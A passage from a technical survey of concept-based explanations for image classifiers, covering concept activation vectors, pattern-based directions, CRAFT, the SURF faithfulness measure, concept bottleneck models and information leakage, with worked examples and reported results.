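The output in the top row depends only on brightness, but the sensitivity along the reading direction is −1 for every picture (−0.71 if the vector is scaled to length 1), which wrongly suggests that beds count against the class. The output in the bottom row equals s + 2d, so beds raise it, but the sensitivity along the reading direction is 0. In practice, the fitted direction would tilt slightly one way or the other in each run, and the TCAV score would be 0 in some runs and 1 in others. Its average over 500 runs could then be close to 0.5, and the significance test would discard a concept that matters.

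The second unit carries no information about beds, but it gets a negative weight because it cancels the brightness in the first unit. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use the term "distractor" for anything that varies in the layer but is unrelated to the concept, whether random noise or another concept. They prove that two common linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine, find directions that deviate from the concept's own direction to reduce the influence of distractors.

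How far the weights turn away from (1, 0) depends on the noise. Suppose brightness has a variance of 1, and each unit has independent random noise with variance σ². The weights that best separate the pictures are then (1, −1/(1 + σ²)). Without noise, they are (1, −1), and when the noise varies as much as the brightness, they are (1, −0.5). They approach (1, 0) only when the noise varies much more than the brightness.

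The scale of a unit's responses causes a similar problem. If the first unit's responses were 1,000 times larger, its entry in the writing direction would also be 1,000 times larger, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression would be 1,000 times smaller. Pahde and colleagues note that people who fit these vectors commonly skip the rescaling that would reduce the problem.

### Replacing the weights with a difference of averages

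Pahde and colleagues propose to reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activity, they predict each unit's activity from the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this gives a simple formula:

v = (average activity with the concept) − (average activity without it)

They call the result a pattern-based vector. In the example, if average brightness is the same in both sets, it cancels out and the difference is exactly (1, 0).

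To test this in trained networks, they needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, while the other parts varied at random. For each picture, the true direction is the layer's activity when the picture contains the concept minus its activity when the same picture doesn't.

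In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and for all three collections, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights. The weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, as one would expect if reading and writing directions differ. Pahde and colleagues still suggest using the weights to detect whether a concept is present.

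Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to test TCAV itself, because a network has to use the defining part to classify them. They measured how far the score was from 0.5, a distance that can be at most 0.5. Pattern-based vectors reached that maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, but the classifiers' weights did not. In ResNet18, every kind of vector reached it, including those that located the parts poorly. This may be because only an average and a weighted sum separate ResNet18's last block from the class scores, in which case TCAV can only be 0 or 1 for any direction, even a meaningless one. The measure also ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 for the part that defines a class would count as perfect.

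A better test of whether a direction matters is to train the network not to use it. Pahde and colleagues applied a method called RR-ClArC, one of those in Delzer and Bender's comparison, which continues training with a penalty on sensitivity along the unwanted direction:

penalty = (∇h(a(x)) · v)²

They then measured accuracy on test pictures that all contained the artefact.

| Network and artefact | No correction | Weights of a support vector machine | Pattern-based vector |
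|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, timestamps | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamps | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The pattern-based vector did better in three of the four cases. In ResNet18, however, it reduced accuracy on skin photographs without timestamps from 84% to 76%. Correcting for band-aids, which really occur in the skin photographs, did not improve accuracy in either of these networks. Pahde and colleagues attribute this partly to band-aids having had little influence on the networks before the correction.

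The difference of averages can include other features that tend to occur with the concept. If pictures with beds are also brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the output x₂ gets a sensitivity of 0.5 to beds, although adding a bed would not change it. This is the same error as mistaking an association for the causal concept effect. Pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept would avoid it, but they require an editor or an image generator.

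### Learning both directions together

Pahde and colleagues' method needs labelled pictures of each concept, but Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for concepts without labels and learn a reading and a writing direction for each one. They describe the activity at each position of a layer as a sum of writing directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, plus distractors and a constant. A good reading direction has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's writing direction and 0 with every distractor. In the two-unit example, the reading direction (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the concept's writing direction, (1, 0), and 0 with the direction for brightness, (1, 1).

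The method learns all the directions in one optimisation, with several requirements:

- Each position should activate only a few reading directions, because a patch of an image usually shows only a few concepts.
- The writing direction of a concept follows from how the layer's activity varies with the reading, using only the positions where the concept is present.
- Each reading direction should be perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other concepts.
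- If the activity shifts to a point where every concept detector is undecided, the network's class probabilities should be as uncertain as possible. This ties the directions to what the later layers do.

Doumanoglou and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with three concepts and two distractors, written along known directions in an eight-dimensional space. It recovered the writing directions almost perfectly and read the concept strengths with an average error of 0.06. Without the requirement that directions be perpendicular, the error was 0.31 and the writing directions were less accurate. The data followed the same equations as the method, so this test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

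Photographs provide no known directions to compare the learned ones with, so the researchers repeatedly altered pictures to make a concept's detector respond more strongly and recorded the direction in which the hidden activity moved. About 90% of the learned writing directions in ResNet18 and EfficientNet had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Because the alterations were made to strengthen the detector's response, a detector that responds to folded fabric instead of beds could also pass this test.

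They also compared the learned directions with two alternatives in a ResNet18 trained on Places365. The first treated each unit as a direction, and the second used principal component analysis (PCA) to pick the directions along which the activity varies most. To measure influence, they shifted the activity along each direction and recorded how consistently the class probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

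| 512 directions in ResNet18 | Average precision of the detectors for their labels | Average IoU with the labelled concept | Average influence on the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Single units | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Learned pairs | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The directions that best matched nameable concepts had the least influence on the output, which casts doubt on the assumption that a network decides by the concepts people recognise in it. A direction that mixes many concepts may have more influence because a shift along it changes all of them at once. The learned pairs still had considerable influence, so the result does not mean that the concepts are irrelevant, only that how well a direction matches a concept does not indicate how much it affects the output.

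### Different pictures of the same concept

A concept activation vector also depends on the pictures that define the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted vectors for 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with pictures from ADE20K and once with pictures from Pascal, another annotated collection. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC (the chance that a picture with the concept gets a higher value than one without it) of 92% for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

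| Concept | AUC with ADE20K | AUC with Pascal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Box | 83.0% | 80.1% | 0.086 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |

Two vectors this far apart can give sensitivities of opposite sign for the same photograph, and their accuracy at detecting the concept does not show which one to trust.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the picture collections differ. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20K pictures. The two-unit example shows how the vectors can differ even if the network always represents beds along (1, 0). In a collection where brightness varies, the classifier learns the weights (1, −1). In a collection where every picture is equally bright, the second unit is constant and the weights are (1, 0). With hundreds of units and many distractors, the two classifiers'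 weight vectors could end up almost perpendicular. A difference of averages might agree better across collections, but it would still include whatever else differs between pictures with and without the concept.

Labels for single units also changed with the collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 units with both ADE20K and Pascal, and 60 of them received very different names. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. They recommend using a collection that resembles the network's training pictures.

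### Pictures altered to change the score

Brown and Kvinge showed that altering the example pictures of a concept can change its TCAV score, even when the network and the class photographs stay the same. They changed each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. For stripes, they adjusted 40 pictures so that the activity they produced in one hidden layer moved towards the average activity for 1,000 unrelated pictures. People can still see stripes in the altered pictures.

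An attack that altered the pictures of stripes lowered the score of "stripes" for the class "zebra" from 0.69 to 0.29 in one layer of InceptionV1 and from 0.90 to 0.39 in the next. The network still classified every zebra exactly as before, so its dependence on stripes had not changed. Altering pictures of corgis to resemble a honeycomb texture in the hidden layer raised the score of "corgi" for the class "honeycomb". Pictures altered for InceptionV1 also lowered the stripes score in a MobileNetV2 and in most of the tested blocks of a vision transformer, so an attacker doesn't need the exact network under study.

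Few researchers have to worry about deliberate tampering with their example pictures, but random noise in the pictures also lowered the score, from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer and from 0.69 to 0.61 in another. It made almost no difference in two deeper layers. Pattern-based vectors would still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks, because they are computed from the average activity of the concept pictures, which the attack shifts.

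### Small shifts and whole concepts

Even along the right direction, a derivative describes only the effect of a very small shift. Suppose the score for a class is min(s, 1), which stops rising once s reaches 1. In a picture with s = 3, the sensitivity to s is 0, but removing the concept would lower the score from 1 to 0. Now suppose the score is 10 + 0.1 × s and the network picks the class whenever its score exceeds 5. The sensitivity is positive in every picture, so TCAV is 1, but removing the concept never changes the answer.

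Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, make the same objection, that sensitivity scores cannot show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for an answer. They erase concepts from the hidden activity instead, which means changing the activity until it has no component along the concept's direction. They then look for two kinds of smallest sets:

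- sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all the other concepts on the list are erased;
- sets of concepts whose erasure changes the answer.

Searching for sets of concepts matters because erasing one concept at a time can miss concepts that can substitute for each other, just as ablating one unit at a time can miss such units. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the classification, while for others it changed only when the researchers erased "bay" and "countryside" together. They tested ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP on everyday photographs and satellite images, and a few short explanations covered most of the pictures in each group.

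Erasure measures a change in the answer itself, so it comes closer to the decision than a derivative does, but it depends on having the right directions. Canizales and colleagues take theirs from CLIP's text encoder and use fitted linear maps to translate between CLIP and each of the other networks. Errors in these maps could make them erase something other than the named concept, and erasing one concept can also change the strength of others. To keep the search manageable, they assume that if a network still gives its original answer with some concepts erased, restoring any of those concepts won't change that answer. Their experiments support this assumption for their models, but it could fail in a network where one concept counts against another.

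## How much of the output a set of concepts accounts for

The experiments so far test whether a particular concept, or the hidden activity that carries it, matters to the output. A concept can matter and still explain little. Suppose a network computes

bedroom score = 2 × bed + 1 × lamp + 3 × T

where T is a texture that nobody has named. Removing the bed lowers the score, so beds matter. But a picture that contains all three scores 6, and beds and lamps account for only 3 of that. To find out how much a set of concepts explains, a researcher has to rebuild the output from those concepts and compare it with the real one.

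A surrogate is the simpler model that does the rebuilding. For a picture x, an explanation E(x) lists how much of each concept the picture contains and how important each concept is. The surrogate s turns this list into class scores. If φ(x) is the network's own output and d is a measure of distance, then

unfaithfulness = average over all pictures of d(φ(x), s(E(x)))

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) uses this definition to compare methods. A low value shows that the concepts are enough to reproduce the output, but it does not prove that the network computes its output from them. For example, a window detector can predict the answer "bedroom" without affecting that answer.

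### Extracting concepts without labels

A list of concepts that people have drawn up in advance may leave out T. Some methods therefore extract the concepts from the network's own activity. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, do this for one class at a time:

1. Collect the pictures that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from them, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, and record a late layer's activity, averaged over positions. This gives a table A with one row per crop and one column per unit.
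3. Find two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is as close as possible to A:

   A ≈ U × W

Each row of W is a concept, written as a direction in the layer. Each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. If a concept seems to mix several things, the procedure is repeated in an earlier layer on the 10% of crops that contain the most of it.

For example, if a crop's activity is (4, 2, 1) and the concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the crop contains 2 of the first concept and 1 of the second. A person then names each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

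To estimate importance, Fel and colleagues vary the amounts of the concepts at random, rebuild the activity, and pass it through the rest of the network. They then compute the total Sobol index of each concept, which is the share of the variance in the class score Y that would remain if all the other amounts were fixed:

S_k = E[Var(Y | all amounts except k)] / Var(Y)

If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, and the amounts m₁ and m₂ are independent with equal variance, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. They are the same for Y = 3m₁ − m₂, so the index does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

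Deleting concepts in the order of their Sobol indices changed the class score faster than deleting them in the order of their TCAV scores. Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new pictures. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's concepts were right 95.5% of the time in the last of three sessions, compared with 84.1% for Grad-CAM heat maps and 62.9% in the baseline group. For two species of fox, participants who saw CRAFT's concepts were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 58.8% in the baseline group. Neither test measures how much of the output the concepts reproduce.

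### What was wrong with the earlier measures

Each new extraction method came with its own measure of faithfulness, and nobody had compared these measures. Most involved deleting concepts in order of importance and recording the effect on the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja reject this approach because setting a concept to zero may disturb other concepts and may produce activity that the network never encounters in practice. The same concerns arose with the deletion and ablation experiments.

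ICE and ConceptSHAP instead used a surrogate, which rebuilds the hidden activity from the concepts and passes it to the network's own last layer. ConceptSHAP trains an extra two-layer network for the rebuilding. Kumar and Ahuja object that a person reading the explanation cannot follow this calculation, so the surrogate's success is weak evidence of what the reader has learned. Both surrogates also ignore the importance scores, so the scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result. Both measure the error only for the correct or the predicted class.

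Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, starts from the last layer, where the score of class i is the product of the hidden activity h and the class's weights fᵢ, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant,

yᵢ = h · fᵢ = |fᵢ| × (h · vᵢ), where vᵢ = fᵢ / |fᵢ|

So the last layer already has the form of an explanation, with one direction vᵢ per class and one importance |fᵢ|. SURF replaces them with the K concepts of whichever method it is testing:

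ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁p₁ + αᵢ₂p₂ + … + αᵢ_K p_K

Here p_k is the amount of concept k in the picture, and αᵢ_k is its importance for class i. The surrogate needs no training.

SURF measures the surrogate's average error on the class scores and its error on the probabilities. The probability error is ½ × Σ|Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ| and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Both choose the first class, but the probability error is ½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20.

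Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on explanations of known quality. They used a ResNet-50 that classified Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with 95.6% accuracy. The last layer itself served as the perfect explanation. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and then its directions as well. The table gives the share of pictures on which the surrogate and the network agree, followed by the probability error.

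| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

ICE's measure could not detect when concept importances were random, and ConceptSHAP's measure scored a completely random explanation far higher than the perfect one. SURF passed the check, but its surrogate has the same form as the network's last layer, so the perfect explanation was certain to get a perfect score. The check shows that SURF detects random damage to an explanation, but it doesn't establish that SURF ranks realistic explanations correctly.

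### Scores for seven extraction methods

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods, each with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same answer as ResNet-50 | Probability error, ResNet-50 | VGG11 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.847 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
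| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |

Even the sparse autoencoder, which nearly always predicted the same class as the ResNet-50, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, partly because most of them find a class's concepts only in pictures of that class. The five concepts for "piano" then describe a picture of a crab badly, so the surrogate's piano score for the crab is wrong. Adding concepts hardly helped CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP or ICE. MCD and HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions, improved steadily as concepts were added and then levelled off.

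Part of the error arises because SURF uses importance scores as weights in a sum, which the scores from CRAFT and ICE were not designed to be. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance, and ICE's TCAV scores are based on counting pictures. But for MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the last layer's weights along each direction. The poor results for CRAFT and ICE therefore show that multiplying amounts by their importances gives the wrong scores, but the directions may be better than the table suggests. SURF applies only to the last layer, because the path from earlier layers to the output is not a weighted sum.

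### A network whose output is a sum over concepts

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, remove the need for a surrogate by changing the network. They use B-cos layers, which have no constant terms. For weights w of length 1 and input x, a unit computes

output = |cos(w, x)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

where cos(w, x) measures how well the input's direction matches the weights, and B is a fixed number. For any given picture, this is a weighted sum of the inputs, and so is a whole chain of such layers. The researchers insert a sparse autoencoder, also without constant terms in its encoder, and the later layers receive only the activity that it rebuilds from its concepts. Each class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture, for example, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

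Accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the original B-cos networks. Deleting concepts in order of their contribution lowered the class score and accuracy faster than deleting them in order of Sobol indices or gradients. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed when a few concepts were removed, but those concepts contribute to every decision, so they can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

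Removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than the concept contributed, because the weights change with the input. For example, if B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and a picture has one unit of each of two concepts, so x = (1, 1), the output is 1.39 and the concepts contribute 0.59 and 0.79. Without the second concept, the output falls to 0.36, a drop of 1.03 rather than 0.79. The contributions add up to the whole output, but predicting the output without a concept would still require an ablation.

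### Networks that decide through named concepts

FaCT's concepts have no names until someone supplies them, whereas Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) start with named concepts in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, train each unit to predict its concept, and compute the decision from these units alone. They tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs.

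The two halves were trained in three ways. In the independent version, the second half learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the first half's predictions. In the joint version, both halves learn together, so the concept scores can adapt to the task.

| Network | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Typical error of the x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
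| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard, without concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on birds and not at all on x-rays. The best argument for it is that when a person corrects a concept score, the decision changes accordingly. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change its score. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the standard network.

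### Information that leaks through the concept scores

A concept score can contain information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.92 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both scores indicate black wings, but the next layer can use the difference between them to separate the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In task leakage, a concept score contains more information about the class than the true concept does, as in the crow and raven example. In inter-concept leakage, it contains more information about other concepts than the true labels do.

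In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to name the species in bird photographs from the attributes that annotators had recorded for each picture. The best classifier was correct 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck networks exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict limit on the accuracy these attributes allow, because a single online worker annotated each picture and a network may detect finer differences than yes-or-no labels record.

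The training labels are also a problem. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. These labels agree with the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time, often because the attribute isn't visible. A network that detected only what each picture shows would therefore match the labels about 82% of the time, far below the 97% that Koh and colleagues obtained. Their network probably recognises the species and fills in its usual attributes.

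To test this, Saralajew and colleagues let each concept score depend only on a small patch of the image. A probe's accuracy in predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the class information had come from outside the patches. Even the local scores were unreliable, because those for the body, wing and tail often depended on the head.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes such leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. In principle, one unit could encode the entire picture and still predict its concept.

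Almudévar and colleagues had networks predict an object's shape in MPI3D, a collection of controlled images, from concepts that carry almost no information about shape. An ordinary bottleneck network was right 99.9% of the time. They then added a penalty that pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent, which leaves little room for other information. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, while the concept predictions stayed perfect. Most of the original accuracy had therefore come from information other than the concepts.

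The penalty reduced accuracy less on birds, where the concepts are more informative. The ordinary bottleneck reached 77.6%, and the penalised versions reached 78.3%, 77.4% and 73.5% as the penalty grew. Some leakage remained at every setting. The best argument for the penalised design is that corrections work more reliably. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting many concepts could even raise the error.

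Some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues and Saralajew and colleagues accept. Low leakage also does not guarantee a sound design. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which compares bottleneck designs, an energy-based version had a task leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for the ordinary design, but only because it predicted the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

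### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Few image datasets have concept labels for every image, so a post-hoc bottleneck takes its concepts from another annotated dataset or from a model such as CLIP. It keeps a trained network frozen, learns a projection from the network's hidden activations to concept scores, and trains a new classifier on those scores. Its main strengths are that it needs no concept labels for the images being classified and that it loses little accuracy when the list of concepts is long.

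*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that this accuracy is weak evidence. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, random projections did about as well as the same number of real concepts. This happens because, with enough projections, the new classifier can undo the mixing, as a later layer can undo a rotation of the units.

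For a stricter test, they used drawings of single objects in 36 classes, with each class defined by a shape, a colour and a texture. They replaced the learned classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with the learned classifier | Accuracy with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the same task | 100% | 100% |
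| True labels, pictures of a different kind | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed in the learned classifier's results. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out, but consistent errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, teach the projection the wrong concept. The 4%, compared with 2.8% for guessing, is probably an extreme case, because Grounding DINO learned from natural images and these were geometric shapes on white. The size of the problem is harder to measure for photographs because their true concepts are seldom known.

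### Routing the output through concept vectors

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, proposed a wrapper intended to make the output depend on the concepts. The wrapper computes one vector per concept from the last hidden layer of a frozen network. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents the concept's presence, and its direction can describe how the concept appears. A new output layer receives only these vectors, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to the output.

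Three optional training penalties strengthen the link between the concepts and the output. They penalize the network when absent concepts affect the output, when the present concepts don't suffice for the right output, and when the concepts' separate effects don't add up to the total. The bird experiment did not use these penalties, so it tests only the architecture. Rountree and colleagues set each concept to absent in turn and measured the change in the output. Concepts labelled as present accounted for 91.3% of the total change, compared with 41.6% in the bottleneck network of Koh and colleagues.

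This measure counts any effect of an absent concept as a fault, although the absence of a red wing is a good reason not to answer "red-winged blackbird". The wrapper also predicted the attributes with 99.6% accuracy, using the same species-level labels, so by Saralajew and colleagues' reasoning its "yellow belly" vector may largely encode the species. The strongest argument for the wrapper is that all the information reaching its output passes through the concept vectors. The bird comparison does not include species accuracy, so it does not show how much accuracy the wrapper loses, if any. In a car-racing simulation, the wrapper's error in steering and speed was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for an earlier wrapper, although both could complete the task.

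Rountree and colleagues state that they measure effects only inside the wrapper. For birds, they trained the new output layer on the correct species rather than on the frozen network's predictions, so nothing in the training makes the wrapper classify birds for the same reasons as the original network. The frozen network's last layer may still rely on the background or on unnamed features. Post-hoc bottlenecks have the same limitation when a new classifier replaces the old one.

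Even if the wrapper and the original network give the same answers, the wrapper's explanation may not apply to the original, since two networks can identify the same species for different reasons. To show that it applies, a researcher would have to change the yellow belly in the picture, or the hidden activity that represents it, and check that the original network's score changes as the wrapper's does.
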